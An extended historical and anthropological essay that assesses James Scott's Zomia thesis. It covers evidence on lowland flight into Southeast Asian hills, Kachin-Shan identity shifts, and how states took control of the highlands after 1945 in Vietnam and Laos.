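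For *A zone of refuge in Southeast Asia?*, Lieberman went through Scott's references and concluded that these four were Scott's only reliable evidence of people going uphill to escape a Southeast Asian kingdom. Some of Scott's other examples, such as the Pwo Karen and the northern Chin, already lived in the hills and moved to more remote ones. Others left their homes, but nobody recorded where they went. Around 1800 the missionary Father Sangermano wrote that whole families had left Burma to escape the king's demands, and that a river once lined with houses now had very few villages. He did not mention the hills. An English observer wrote that people were leaving Lower Burma for "other countries".

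Lieberman also looked for cases that Scott had missed. Two European accounts of Pegu describe flight into the jungle, but neither specifies whether the jungle was in the hills. A Burmese chronicle tells of a prince who failed to win the throne in 1714, fled into the wilds and had a son with a tribal woman. The son later claimed the throne. *Zomia reconsidered* reports that Lieberman judged all this "a rather limited record of displacement and flight", with central Vietnam as a possible exception.

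Scott agreed that many people only moved to another lowland district or another master. He and Lieberman therefore disagree mainly about the people who left the lowlands altogether. Four cases over several centuries cannot show how many there were.

### Stories of a lost valley

Many hill peoples say their ancestors once grew irrigated rice in the lowlands. Scott thought there were enough of these stories to show that people fairly often moved from irrigated rice to swidden.

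The best-known legends, those of the Akha, Lahu, Hmong and Mien, are about leaving China, so Lieberman does not count them as evidence of flight from Burmese or Thai kings. A reader commenting beneath *Zomia reconsidered* describes a similar tradition from northeastern India, in which the ancestors scattered to escape forced labour on the Great Wall of China. A historian could not tell from such a story alone whether it preserves a real memory of Chinese labour demands or whether a later storyteller added the most famous building project he had heard of.

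Lieberman also takes up two reasons for caution from F. K. Lehman, an anthropologist who studied the Chin. Trade and politics brought the Chin into closer contact with the plains in the twentieth century, and Lehman suspected that this encouraged them to invent an older history of dealings with the lowlands. The Chin also liked to say that their ancestors had fought the agents of "the Burmese king", but the opponents had usually been bandits or local strongmen.

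Even an accurate legend of valley origins may be true of only a few families. If a respected clan came from the valley and its neighbours married into it, the whole village could come to tell the clan's story as its own.

### Where did the missing lowlanders go?

Lowland populations sometimes fell sharply. According to Scott, the Burmese invasions of 1549–69 and the 1760s emptied the country around the Siamese capital so thoroughly that its population had only just recovered by 1920. When Bò-daw-hpaya invaded Siam in 1785, half of his army of perhaps 300,000 men disappeared.

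A missing soldier could have died of disease, been captured or gone home by a back road instead of fleeing to the hills. Taxpayers missing from the royal registers had not necessarily gone to the hills either. Scott concedes that it is impossible to judge how many deserters and displaced villagers ended up there. Depopulation shows little more than that there were plenty of potential refugees.

Some lowlanders came to the hills as prisoners. Kachin and Karenni raiders sold some of their captives and kept others, and Scott counts this as one of the ways valley people became hill people. He is right that captives joined the hill population, but they had not chosen to leave the state. Even proof that half the ancestors of a Kachin village came from the valleys would therefore not show that the village descended from fugitives.

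Religious dissenters are better evidence of deliberate escape. In the late nineteenth century the Zawti, a Buddhist reform sect, settled in the Shan Hills after apparently being driven out of Burma proper. Michael Mendelson, a historian of Burmese Buddhism, suspected that other banned sects had done the same for centuries, though he offered this as a lead for further research. But princes ruled the Shan Hills, so these monks still lived under state rule.

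### Maroons, Tengger and Luzon

Scott supported his argument with places where refugees undoubtedly settled. Escaped slaves lived in the swamps of Florida and the forests of Brazil. Serfs who fled Russian estates helped create the Cossacks. For Southeast Asia, he relied on two groups of islanders.

The first group lives in the Tengger highlands of eastern Java. When Majapahit, Java's last great Hindu-Buddhist kingdom, collapsed in the early sixteenth century, some of the defeated population took refuge there. Later arrivals included rebels whom the Dutch had beaten and villagers escaping slave raids. The anthropologist Robert Hefner found that the highlanders still had a Hindu priesthood but no castes, courts or aristocracy. Every year they throw offerings into a volcano to commemorate their ancestors' escape from Muslim armies. This is a strong case because the legend, the religion and the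 recorded wars are consistent with one another.

The second is northern Luzon, in the Philippines. Scott followed the anthropologist Felix Keesing, who believed that its mountains had been almost uninhabited until lowlanders fled there from Spanish missions and forced labour. Archaeologists have since dug in Ifugao, the part of these mountains famous for its rice terraces. Leadbetter and Sastrawan, in *Do mountains kill states?* (2024), report that people were living in the village of Old Kiyyangan by about 1050 CE, five centuries before the Spanish invasion of 1565. Before about 1300, the villagers ate mostly starchy plants such as taro, yam and breadfruit.

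The excavators did find signs of refugees. The village grew, and its people took up rice, at about the time the Spanish conquered the lowlands. The most likely explanation is that lowlanders joined an existing hill community and that together they built enough terraces to feed everyone. Ifugao then stayed independent for most of the Spanish period. Nobody knows what share of its population came from the lowlands.

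This history is probably a better guide to the Massif than the Florida swamps are. Lieberman objects that Scott's American refuges were effectively empty until runaways reached them. People born in such a place would be descended from fugitives, but where farmers already live, the newcomers may be a majority or a tiny minority. Scott himself reports that Gonzalo Aguirre Beltrán, whose book *Regions of Refuge* gave Scott the phrase, thought most people in Latin America's refuge regions had never fled. In Aguirre Beltrán's view, the Spanish had left them alone because their land was not worth taking. Scott prefers later research that gives flight a much bigger role there.

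### How early did people leave China?

Scott thought that Chinese expansion had driven more people into the hills than all the Southeast Asian kingdoms together. Between 1700 and 1850, about three million Chinese settlers and soldiers entered the southwest, raising the Chinese share of its population to 60 per cent. Scott also reproduces a Chinese encyclopedia's count of uprisings under the Ming, which lists 218 in Guangxi and 91 in Guizhou.

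A count of uprisings shows where people fought, which is only loosely related to where they went afterwards. The encyclopedia also lists no uprisings in Guizhou before the Ming, perhaps partly because no province had that name until 1413.

Scott's account of the migrations relied heavily on *China's March toward the Tropics* (1954), by the geographer Herold Wiens. Lieberman points out that Wiens wrote about movements inside what is now China and almost nothing about Southeast Asia. The earliest specific migration into the peninsula that Lieberman could find in Scott's book followed the Lahu defeat of 1807. Michaud, the other authority on the question, thinks hill peoples first migrated from southern China in substantial numbers in the 1860s, and the Hmong evidence fits this. The Tai came much earlier, perhaps from the twelfth century, but mostly became valley rice farmers with kings of their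 own.

These dates strongly support Scott's case for a short period, but they do not support a continuous flow into the peninsula over two thousand years. In Thailand, the Hmong, Lahu, Akha, Mien and Lisu all came from China, so the ancestors of much of the hill population did arrive within the last two centuries or so, many of them escaping war or Chinese rule. But most of these migrants, like the Hmong, were already hill farmers before they left.

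Lieberman's objection is weaker for the highlands inside China, which are also part of Scott's Zomia and where the Zhuang and Yi alone number 24 million. People could have moved from the plains of Hunan or Guangxi into nearby mountains many centuries before anyone crossed into Laos. Wiens had no doubt that the ancestors of today's hill peoples had once lived in the plains. Chinese migrants also joined the hill peoples. One historian whom Scott quotes found that before the mid-fifteenth century, Chinese migrants on the Yao frontier became Yao more often than Yao became Chinese. But some of these migrants went to trade or find land, motives that Scott lists alongside escaping taxes and the law.

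### Who was there first?

Lieberman next argues that people lived in the hills long before there were nearby kingdoms to escape. He cites prehistoric archaeology and written evidence of hill peoples in Burma in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Scott never denied that the hills had earlier inhabitants, but replied, in effect, that they were few. However, the geographer Paul Wheatley, whom he quotes on empty mountains, was writing about the islands. The excavations at Ifugao have also shown that it is risky to call a mountain range empty before anyone has dug there.

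A small early population could also have grown large without any refugees. Suppose 10,000 people lived in a hill district in the year 800. At 0.2 per cent a year, the rate Reid often used for Southeast Asia, the population would have reached about 74,000 by 1800. Wars and epidemics would have interrupted this growth, but we can still infer very little from sparse early settlement about whose descendants later filled the hills.

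Ancient DNA can help with part of this question. If people buried in the hills before the first kingdoms closely resembled the present inhabitants, that would count against a large later influx. A change in ancestry would be harder to interpret, because the newcomers might have been fugitives, captives or hill farmers looking for land, and DNA cannot show whether they had been subjects of a state. Comparing hill and lowland populations is also difficult, because kings settled captives from the hills in the lowlands for centuries. The genetic evidence is clearest for peoples like the Hmong, whose ancestors separated from the southern Chinese thousands of years before either group had a state to flee, so they are unlikely to be descended mainly from runaway Chinese peasants.

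### Swidden without a state

Scott wrote that hill farming, legends and social organisation bear "strong traces" of escape. If that were so, a people's way of life would be evidence of where its ancestors came from, even without documents.

Lieberman tested this by examining places with no strong state nearby. According to *Zomia reconsidered*, he found that the peoples of interior Borneo had nearly all the features Scott thought were defences against the state, including swidden farming and a great many local languages, even though no predatory lowland kingdom had surrounded them. The comparison is imperfect because Brunei was a sultanate on the coast, and another reader of *Zomia reconsidered* remarks that colonial rule and outside traders certainly pushed some people upriver.

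But these pressures came late in the history of the interior. Archaeology's *The Landscape of Memory* reports sago plots up to 2,300 years old in the Kelabit highlands of Borneo, and signs of widespread forest burning going back at least 6,000 years. The burning may mean people were already tending trees for food.

New Guinea is a clearer case. Malay slave raiders and Indonesian traders reached parts of its western coast, but Lieberman finds that they had little or no effect on the western interior and none on what is now Papua New Guinea. Yet the island's highlanders farmed, lived in small communities without kings, and spoke a great variety of languages.

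These comparisons mean that we cannot identify the descendants of refugees by the way they farm or by the number of languages in the next valley. People may still have fled in the Massif, but to show that they did, Scott has to rely on the documents and legends, which are thin evidence.

### A capital on a mountain

Scott also assumes that mountains were poor places for states, so lowland habits in the hills would tend to have come from the lowlands. Leadbetter and Sastrawan chose three places outside his Zomia to see whether this assumption holds elsewhere in Southeast Asia. One was Ifugao, and in the other two, states were established in the mountains.

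The Kulen mountains rise about 30 kilometres north of Angkor, the capital of the Khmer empire in Cambodia. According to eleventh-century inscriptions, the kingdom was founded in these mountains around 802. Archaeologists have used airborne lasers to map the ground beneath the trees, tracing a planned city across 144 square kilometres, with temples, dams, a probable palace and a huge reservoir. Some of its monuments were never finished. The city was older than Angkor, and its builders seem to have tried out waterworks that their successors later used on the plain.

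Hindu temples from the seventh or eighth century stand on the Dieng plateau in central Java, more than 2,000 metres up. In 854 a nobleman gave farmland to a monastery there. Several stone staircases, each with more than a thousand steps, connected the plateau with the country below. Further east, on the slopes of the volcanoes Merapi and Merbabu, scribes copied Hindu, Buddhist and Islamic texts in their own script between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries.

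Rulers could evidently reduce the friction of terrain when they wanted something from a mountain, such as water for Angkor or a sacred site in Java. But both places were close to large lowland populations, unlike much of the Massif. These cases weaken the claim that "civilizations can't climb hills", a phrase Scott liked, more than they weaken his account of the remote parts of Yunnan or Laos.

Hindus were building temples at Dieng, in the mountains of Java, about eight hundred years before Majapahit fell, so Hindu priests in Java's mountains need not descend from refugees. The Tengger case is convincing because there is separate evidence of the wars and migrations. Comparable evidence is rare for the peoples of the Massif.

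### Would anyone have written it down?

Scott expected little evidence of flight to the hills. The official story in China and the valley kingdoms was that barbarians came to court to be civilised, so it had no place for subjects who left for the hills. Once a family had moved there and changed its way of life, officials would have assumed its children came from people who had always lived there. A reader commenting on *Zomia reconsidered* defends Scott more simply, arguing that people who leave without the state noticing will not appear in its archives. Michaud, who disagrees with Scott on much else, had also written that highlanders could "to some extent" be seen as refugees displaced by war.

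This is a good reason not to treat the lack of records as proof that nobody went, but it isn't evidence that people did, since the archives would look much the same if hardly anyone had gone. Some records of people leaving do exist. Qing writers had a word for Chinese subjects who went over to the barbarians, *Hanjian*, or "traitors to the Han", and Lieberman found detailed reports of unauthorised movement in Burma. Officials would have had an easier time tracing a farmer to a neighbouring nobleman's estate than into the mountains, so these reports probably undercount flight uphill, though nobody knows by how much.

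Literacy offers one indirect check on whether most hill people descended from refugees. Scott estimates that fewer than one person in a hundred could read, but Lieberman puts literacy in Burma at about 50 per cent in 1800, a figure that seems to be for men. If Lieberman is right, a large flight from Burma in Bò-daw-hpaya's time would have brought thousands of readers into the hills. Their grandchildren could have lost the ability to read, but somebody would probably have noticed that the first generation had it.

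### Some, many or most?

"Descended from refugees" can mean that some of a person's ancestors were refugees or that most were. Ten generations back, a family tree has 1,024 places. If lowland fugitives filled one in a hundred of them, the person would have about ten refugee ancestors in that generation. Most hill people may well descend from refugees in the first sense, though far more of their ancestors would never have fled.

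Scott's claim is interesting only if fugitives make up most of hill people's ancestry, which depends on how many came and for how long. Suppose 100 lowlanders settled each year in a hill district with a constant population of 100,000, and had as many children as everyone else. The newcomers would account for 22 per cent of the district's ancestry after 250 years, 39 per cent after 500 and 63 per cent after 1,000. Chroniclers could easily miss twenty or so families a year, so Scott could be right despite the poor records. But if only 20 people came each year, their share after 1,000 years would be 18 per cent. The surviving evidence cannot distinguish between these two rates.

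| Claim | Flight from Southeast Asian kingdoms | Flight from China |
|---|---|---|
| Some people fled to the hills | Strong evidence, from a few cases | Strong evidence |
| Many did | Possible, but hardly documented outside central Vietnam | Strong for the nineteenth century, though many were already hill people; weaker before that |
| Most hill people's ancestry comes from lowlanders who fled | No good evidence | Possible for some peoples inside China; unproven for the Massif |

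The claim that most hill people descended from refugees is weak, but the rest of Scott's argument depends on it less than one might expect. People who had always lived in the hills also faced tax collectors and slave raiders, and they could use distance, scattered fields and movement to evade them just as refugees could. They also already knew the land, while a lowland family that fled uphill had to learn to farm a slope, usually in somebody else's territory, and could fail in the first year.

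## Did people change ethnic identity as their relation to states changed?

Some ancestors of the Kachin were not Kachin themselves, and many people with Kachin grandparents came to call themselves Shan. Asking whether the Kachin descend from refugees overlooks this, because it assumes that their ancestors were Kachin too. Scott argued that such names marked a group's relation to the lowland states at least as much as its descent. If he is right, a family could leave one people and join another by changing what it grew, how it worshipped and whom it obeyed.

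### A chief with two clans

The Kachin and the Shan live side by side in northern Burma. Most Kachin farmed swiddens on the slopes, while the Shan grew irrigated rice in the valleys and held markets every five days. The Burmese writer Mi Mi Khaing describes Shan religious, social and political life as centred on the rule of a *sawbwa*, or prince. Nineteenth-century writers usually treated the Kachin and the Shan as separate races.

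In 1930 Hpaka Lung Hseng, a 79-year-old retired chief, gave evidence to a commission of inquiry in the Northern Shan States. Officials recorded his race as Kachin, with a note that he was a pseudo-Shan, and his religion as Zawti Buddhism, the reform sect that had moved into the Shan Hills. His testimony appears in *Los sistemas políticos de la región montañosa de Birmania* (Leach 1964), the Spanish edition of Edmund Leach's book on the Kachin.

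When Hpaka was a boy, around 1860, his grandfather was the *duwa*, or Kachin chief, of Pao Mo. The Shan ruler of Möng Mao, a state in what is now China, sent a relative to arrange an alliance with the Kachin of the district. The envoy later settled at Pao Mo and exchanged names with the chief's family. After that, Hpaka said, the family became Shan and Buddhist, and prospered. They now belonged to the Hkam clan, the royal house of Möng Mao, so they stayed with the prince when they visited his capital, and his people stayed with them.

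Seventy years later, Hpaka still belonged to a Kachin lineage. Leach concluded that Hpaka thought his family had been both Kachin and Shan throughout.

This is one old man's story, and he had reason to stress his royal connections. But in his account, a prince wanted allies, and a chief's family gained by becoming the prince's relatives. Nobody in it changes identity to escape a state.

Poorer Kachin more often became Shan through work. According to Leach, whom Scott follows here, they served a Shan lord as labourers or soldiers and received Shan wives in return. A man who settled in his wife's valley began to honour her local spirits, cut his ties with his Kachin kin and entered Shan society at the bottom. He might hardly notice the change, because the two peoples shared much of their ritual and he only had to give it a new meaning. Leach estimated that nearly all low-ranking Shan in the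 Kachin Hills came from Kachin commoners or slaves.

Captive wives changed the valley population too. A visitor to Chiang Mai in 1836 described a Shan chief with twenty-eight wives, all of them captives. If every man in a Shan valley married an outsider for two generations, the grandchildren would have three-quarters outsider ancestry, though people would still call them Shan.

### Gumsa and gumlao

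Whole communities could also move towards or away from the Shan model. In *Political Systems of Highland Burma*, Leach described Kachin politics as a compromise between two opposed doctrines, *gumsa* and *gumlao*. Gumsa Kachin had ranked families and hereditary chiefs, and gumlao Kachin rejected both. A gumsa chief who grew powerful enough might try to rule as a Shan prince.

| | Gumlao village | Gumsa chiefdom | Shan principality |
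|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Headman with little power | Hereditary chief | Prince |
| Families | Equal in principle | Ranked | Nobles, commoners and slaves |
| Dues | None to a chief | Labour, and a thigh of each slaughtered animal | Regular taxes and corvée |
| Usual farming | Swidden | Swidden | Irrigated rice |

In Leach's account, a gumsa chief's position was unstable. A family ranked below the families that gave it wives, so a chief gained followers who were also his kin by marrying his female relatives to men of lesser families. If trade or tribute made him rich, he might take an aristocratic Shan wife and set himself up as a prince. He could then no longer marry his daughters to Kachin commoners without losing status among the Shan, and his followers became ordinary subjects. They could accept this, move away, drive him out or kill him.

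A colonial handbook, the *Gazetteer of Upper Burma*, traces the gumlao revolt to a chief who turned down two suitors for his daughter. The suitors killed him and the man he had given her to, then they and their followers deposed many other chiefs. Leach put more weight on villagers' refusal to do forced labour. Scott suspects that gumlao villages more often began without a revolt, when a few families of equal standing left a ranked village and cleared land elsewhere.

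Few real communities matched any of these models exactly. In extracts hosted online by the Freie Universität Berlin, Leach admits that gumsa theory about class was "almost totally inconsistent with Kachin practice". Two lineages of the same clan could be on opposite sides. An ambitious man might take a Shan prince's titles to prove he was an aristocrat, then appeal to gumlao equality when his own chief asked for dues.

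### A cycle or a crisis?

Leach thought that Kachin communities had swung between these forms over about 150 years. His evidence was thin, because he gave a first-hand account of only one community and relied on second-hand sources for the history. The earliest good records date from the start of the nineteenth century and cover only parts of the hills. In his 1964 note, Leach called the equilibrium in his model a fiction and wrote that conditions at the end of a cycle were very different from those at the beginning.

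Sadan gives a more specific explanation in *Translating Gumlao* (2007). She thinks the gumlao movement that Leach found in nineteenth-century sources was a product of an exceptionally violent period. The British were advancing to the west and south of the Kachin, while the Taiping and Muslim rebellions were taking place in China to the east. Sadan thinks that groups caught between these powers were trying to place themselves favourably with several states as much as to resist them.

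She also objects to calling gumlao society egalitarian or anarchist. Even where people had violently overthrown a chief, their kinship system still determined economic relations and ritual rank. F. K. Lehman, writing under his Burmese name, Chit Hlaing, found in *The Central Position of the Shan/Tai as 'Knowledge Brokers'* (2007) that gumlao Kachin had borrowed the principle of equality in merit from Shan Buddhists, so gumlao equality was not purely a hill idea.

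Scott knew of much of this criticism and replied that nobody had denied the basic facts that some Kachin communities were more equal than others and that there had been something like a movement to kill, depose or desert the more autocratic chiefs. That is fair, but it does not show that Kachin society regularly produced such movements, because the record begins during a century of upheaval and we cannot use it to establish what happened in quieter times.

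The people who overthrew their chiefs also kept the ethnic name Kachin, even though they had changed their political order and probably their relations with the Shan.

### Lua on Monday, Thai on Tuesday

Scott went further than Leach, arguing that most hill people had several identities available and used whichever one suited the occasion. The Lua of northern Thailand speak their own language at home, but they know Thai, irrigated farming and Buddhism so well that one of them could, he wrote, be convincingly Lua one day and Thai the next. A person who seems to have changed from Karen to Thai may only have moved to a place where they need the Thai side of their life more often.

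The Shan provide some of the best evidence for this. Chit Hlaing found that in northern Yunnan they present themselves as Tai Nuea, or northern Shan, and stress how Chinese they are. Near the Burmese border, the same people often call themselves Tai Mau, which emphasises their connection with Burma. At the Thai border, Shan prefer to point out how close their language is to Thai. These choices help them trade jade and rubies with buyers from all three countries.

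In the early eighteenth century, Mon and Burmans living together in the Irrawaddy delta differed mainly in language, dress, hairstyle and tattoos. When the Burman kingdom of Ava was gaining power, more people spoke Burmese and tattooed their thighs. When the Mon kingdom of Pegu was stronger, Burmans in its territory cut off their topknots and spoke Mon. Scott suggests that the ability to pass as either must have saved many lives in the wars between them. Switching from Mon to Burman was probably easier than the reverse, because the tattoos were permanent.

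Hill peoples also changed their family histories to accommodate newcomers. A man who married into the Akha could found a new lineage if he honoured the ancestors, had a son and spoke Akha. Some Akha lineages still remember a Chinese, Wa or Tai founder. Kachin chiefs recited genealogies of forty or more generations. Leach considered these genealogies fictional, and anyone who became powerful enough could revise his own.

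All this is good evidence that people crossed ethnic boundaries, but weaker evidence that they kept several identities in order to evade states. A Karen farmer needs to speak Thai to sell vegetables, even if he isn't trying to avoid taxes. The best-documented changes also go from hill to valley, as in Hpaka's family. Scott writes that when a small Shan state collapsed, many recent converts "must have returned to the hills" and taken up their old identities, but he is inferring this and doesn't name a case.

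### New rulers, old names

The theory is easiest to test on groups whose relation to a state changed a great deal, such as the Wa of Ban Hong, on the Chinese side of the border with Burma. They had no kings until 1647, when a general serving the last Ming court appointed one of their leaders king. The new royal family modelled itself on the Shan. According to Chit Hlaing, who interviewed the last king, each king took a wife from a Shan ruling house because other princes would not otherwise have considered him royal. The kings wore Shan regalia, spoke Shan at home and encouraged their subjects to become Buddhists.

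By Leach's reasoning, these Wa should have become Shan, but they remained Wa. Their marriages may explain why. The king had a Shan queen, but the royal family also continued to exchange wives with an allied Wa lineage, so he kept his kinship with his own people. Their villages adopted Shan clothes for everyday wear and kept a Wa costume for formal occasions.

Other groups moved away from a state and also kept their name. In 1973 many Lahu left Kengtung for the hills after a failed revolt against Burmese taxes and corvée, and Scott still calls them Lahu. In Assam in the 1820s, the Singpho, close relatives of the Kachin, lived in the lowlands but, Sadan notes, still worshipped their ancestors in ways that scholars had associated with shifting cultivation.

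Hjorleifur Jonsson, an anthropologist who works with the Mien, is one of Scott's main sources and also one of his critics. Scott said that Jonsson's first book, *Mien Relations*, influenced his view of how pliable hill identities were. The book shows people moving between being state subjects, forest-dwelling clients, independent villagers and foragers. But a review, *Mien relations* (2007), also concludes from it that people can modernise under increasing state control and still keep their identity.

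Jonsson's later book was partly a reply to Scott, as the review *Slow Anthropology* (2015) points out. In another review, also titled *Slow Anthropology*, Porath (2019) summarises the book as a call to study upland peoples through their many relationships with others and the identities they negotiate. On this view, avoiding rulers was only one of the ways hill people dealt with them.

The Mien's documents support Jonsson. Their charters, which they attributed to the Chinese court, allowed them to cross the mountains to find new swiddens and exempted them from taxes, corvée, tolls and kneeling before officials. Scott reads the charters as a bargain on terms that suited the hill people. Jonsson points out that the charters also gave a name to a shifting population and assumed the court had the right to grant it land. Either way, Mien who wanted to be left alone showed officials a document from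 a ruler, so their autonomy rested partly on a recognised tie to a state.

Languages were sometimes stable as well. In the extracts at the Freie Universität Berlin, Leach describes small neighbouring Kachin groups that went to the same Shan market but still spoke completely different languages, while others changed language readily. The Hmong in Thailand are genetically distinct from their neighbours, which also fits badly with constant mixing. A theory of flexible identity has to explain why some groups changed so much more than others, and Scott says little about this.

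### Officials needed a list

In the censuses of 1911 and 1931, British officials in Burma identified a person's "race" by mother tongue, which they defined as the language spoken from the cradle, even if the family no longer used it at home. This method did not work well. In one "Kachin" village of 130 households, people had six mother tongues. The Maru, on the Chinese border, dressed like Kachin and married them, but spoke a language closer to Burmese. Their neighbours called them Kachin, although the Maru did not call themselves that.

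Census categories mattered more once officials used them to appoint chiefs, draw boundaries and set up courts. The British governed the Shan states through some forty Shan princes, although about half of the population had no chiefs. They recognised Kachin districts only if these had a duwa (chief). The *Gazetteer* notes that "republican or democratic communities are no longer permitted" inside the administrative boundary.

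Scott's clearest example of how a state could create an ethnic group comes from Batavia, now Jakarta. The Dutch classified some of the city's residents as a Chinese minority, although these people did not think of themselves as Chinese and married freely with other residents. The Dutch gave them a Chinese quarter and Chinese officials, courts and schools. After about sixty years, the city had a community that considered itself Chinese.

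Chinese officials had long named people by their political status, as with "raw" and "cooked" peoples. After the Ming wars against the Yao, those who accepted imperial rule became *min*, or subjects, and those who refused were Yao. The Communist government later classified people mainly by language. In the 1953 census, most speakers of Zhuang did not identify as Zhuang, and many said they were Han Chinese who could speak the language. People accepted the classification after it began to bring official posts, easier access to higher education and exemption from the one-child policy.

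Hill people also created new groups. The Karenni, or Kayah, were Karen who had worked in the teak forests for the Shan. Chit Hlaing dates their emergence to the end of the eighteenth century, and Scott to the early nineteenth. They took over the teak trade, founded small principalities with Shan-style princes and made the remaining Shan live in a separate settlement as metalworkers. This is strong evidence that politics can produce a new people, but the Karenni were building their own state, which is almost the opposite of the purpose Scott usually gives to hill identities.

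Missionaries gave some groups a common written language. American Baptists devised a script for Sgaw Karen in the 1830s and one for Jinghpaw, the main Kachin language, in the 1890s. Pupils in villages far apart could now read the same Bible and think of themselves as one people. Many Karen are Buddhists or animists, so religion never united them all, but it gave some of them a way to describe their cause. Jonathan Falla, a nurse in a Karen rebel camp in the late 1980s, heard the Karen struggle compared to the Israelites' forty years in the wilderness.

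Army recruitment probably had a similar effect. Scott thinks service as a "martial minority" helped turn Russia's Cossacks into a people, and compares them with the Karen, Kachin and Chin who fought for the British. Recruits from the Kachin mountains included Lisu, Gauri and Nung. Men from these groups who served together as Kachin would have had a new reason to use that name.

Thailand went through something similar without colonial rule. Miles (2009), reviewing Jonsson's *Mien Relations*, praises its account of the "racialisation" of the country's ethnic landscape since the early twentieth century, in which amateur ethnographers of the Siam Society in Bangkok took part.

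Once independent governments claimed every hill and valley as national territory, a group that wanted land or autonomy had good reason to present itself as a nation. Some of these nations now have armies. Colonial officials did not simply invent these nations. According to Fiskesjö, *Being and Becoming Kachin*, Sadan's 2013 history, sets out to explain how modern claims about what it means to be Kachin emerged in response to historical experience. On this account, the Kachin helped make the category that others had used to classify them.

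### Why Scott was worried

Scott feared that readers would think his chapter on ethnicity belittled identities "for which brave men and women have fought and died". Sadan found the chapter in some ways his most penetrating, but thought little in it would surprise anthropologists, so she saw his worry as political. A government could use his argument to dismiss a minority's demands, for example by claiming that there should be no Karen state because colonial officials had imagined the Karen.

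Scott argued that every identity is constructed, including Burman, Han, American and Danish. A name that outsiders imposed could still become a source of pride, especially if the people who bore it suffered for it. He also thought that most people who now call themselves Burman descend from Mon, Karen, Shan, Kachin and others whom Burmese kingdoms absorbed. A government in Burma that rejected Karen claims because Karen identity is constructed would therefore have to reject Burman claims too.

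## How did states take control of the highlands after 1945?

After 1945, governments moved into the highlands mostly for land. Lowland kings had sent men into the hills to bring people back, but postwar governments had less and less need of extra people. Vietnam's population has roughly quadrupled since 1950, to more than 100 million, and its government wanted hill land for settlers and coffee. Governments across the region also wanted timber, rivers to dam and borders that enemies could not slip across.

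Moving away had been one of the hill people's best defences, because a village took its labour with it and left the tax collector with nothing. This worked less well against people who wanted land for coffee, since a village that fled left its land free for them to take.

Reaching the hills also became much easier. A lorry carrying ten tonnes of rice 300 kilometres along a hill road and returning empty might burn roughly 240 litres of diesel, about 2 per cent of the weight of its load. A porter in the hills had nothing left to deliver after 150 kilometres, because he had to feed himself from his load. Aircraft could supply soldiers where there was no road, and a patrol with a radio could call for help the same day.

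Scott thought governments everywhere had adopted a strategy of "engulfment", moving loyal, land-hungry valley people uphill. Vietnam did this on a huge scale. Laos mostly moved hill people downhill instead. In *Unsettling Experiences*, Baird and Shoemaker (2007) attribute this difference largely to Laos's emptier lowlands.

### Coffee land

At the start of the twentieth century, about 240,000 people lived in Vietnam's Central Highlands, nearly all of them from indigenous peoples such as the Jarai and Ede. A century later there were about four million, of whom only a quarter were indigenous. According to Human Rights Watch's *Population Explosion*, the share of Kinh (ethnic Vietnamese) rose from 5 per cent in 1940 to 66 per cent in 1989.

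Settlers also served a military purpose. By the end of 1962 South Vietnam had moved more than 100,000 people into 117 settlements in the highlands, partly as a human barrier against communist infiltration. After 1975 the communist government sent hundreds of thousands more to state plantations and "New Economic Zones". Officials later credited the newcomers with helping to break up FULRO, a highland army that had fought both Vietnamese governments for autonomy. Its last units gave up in 1992.

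Dak Lak province had twenty Kinh residents in 1921. Later figures for the province come from Human Rights Watch and a 2004 American diplomatic cable, Scoop's *Cablegate*.

| Year | Total population | Indigenous share | Indigenous people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 80,000 | at most 95% | at most 76,000 |
| 1975 | 350,000 | 48% | 168,000 |
| 1997 | almost 1.5 million | 20% | almost 300,000 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. It suggests that the indigenous population grew by about three-quarters between 1975 and 1997, while its share fell by more than half. According to the cable, the minorities lost their majority in 1990, which is hard to reconcile with an estimate that Kinh already made up 61 per cent of the province in 1978.

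State farms and forestry companies controlled 86 per cent of the land in Dak Lak, but only a fifth of the province's people lived on it. Many swidden farmers no longer had enough spare land and took up coffee. Then the price of coffee fell by almost nine-tenths between 1995 and January 2002. Kinh growers suffered too, but many minority farmers were already below the poverty line.

In February 2001, several thousand highlanders demonstrated in two of Vietnam's provincial capitals over land, corruption and religious freedom. Many were evangelical Protestants, and police had recently arrested worshippers at an illegal house church. Writenet's *Vietnam* (2006), a paper commissioned by the UN refugee agency, reports that some then fled to Cambodia, where police forced many back. Crossing a border had become a much less reliable way to escape.

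In *Coffee, conflict, and inadvertent state-building in Vietnam*, Lê found that during the coffee boom, settlers tended to arrive first and the government followed. Lê compared districts with more and less land suitable for coffee as the world price changed, much as Fang and Kung did with copper in Qing China. After the price rose in the 1990s, the suitable districts attracted more Kinh migrants. Where more migrants arrived, the number of classrooms, clinics, teachers and officials grew, but migration was less strongly linked to roads and railways.

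Settlers asked the government for these services. They also took land disputes to local boards, whose members were mostly party or state officials and usually Kinh, so each dispute gave the state another reason to be there. Yet the government had not planned this wave of migration, and had tried and failed to send some settlers home. These are early results from doctoral research, and the link between migrants and officials is only a correlation, but they suggest that a state can absorb a highland region partly by accident.

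### Rice from the air

In Laos, the CIA began arming Hmong in 1961 to fight the communist Pathet Lao and their North Vietnamese allies. Vang Pao, an officer in the royal army, led these forces. Other Hmong followed Faydang and fought on the communist side.

American-funded aircraft landed on short mountain airstrips and dropped rice to families who could no longer farm because the men were fighting or the village had moved. Earlier armies had soon run short of food in the hills, but aircraft could feed thousands of people on a ridge for years. Those people then depended on a foreign government to keep funding the flights.

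The war uprooted much of Laos. *Planned Resettlement, Unexpected Migrations and Cultural Trauma in Laos* (Evrard and Goudineau 2004) cites estimates of 27,000 displaced people in 1958 and 730,000 in 1973. In May 1975, as the communists took over, American planes flew out Vang Pao and about 2,500 others but left most of his soldiers behind. More than 300,000 people from Laos, many of them Hmong, eventually fled to Thailand. Estimates of the number of Hmong who died in the war vary too widely to be much use.

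Some of those who stayed went into the forests around Phou Bia, the highest mountain in Laos. They and their descendants, often called the ChaoFa Hmong, have lived much as Scott would have predicted, in small groups that move often and find food in the forest. The army has still pursued them. UNPO, an organisation that advocates for unrepresented peoples, describes a sustained military campaign from 2016 with tanks and heavy artillery, and says that many Hmong have surrendered.

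In August 2020 a group of UN human rights experts wrote to the Lao government about the disappearance of four Hmong. The violence reportedly got worse after the letter became public that October, according to a UN report quoted in ISHR's *Relatives of four members of the Hmong indigenous community*. UNPO's *Hmong Case Timeline* says that soldiers killed a 63-year-old man on 8 March 2021 while he was looking for food. Six days later the provincial authorities closed the Phou Bia jungle to civilians, around the time they announced plans for tourist facilities on the mountain.

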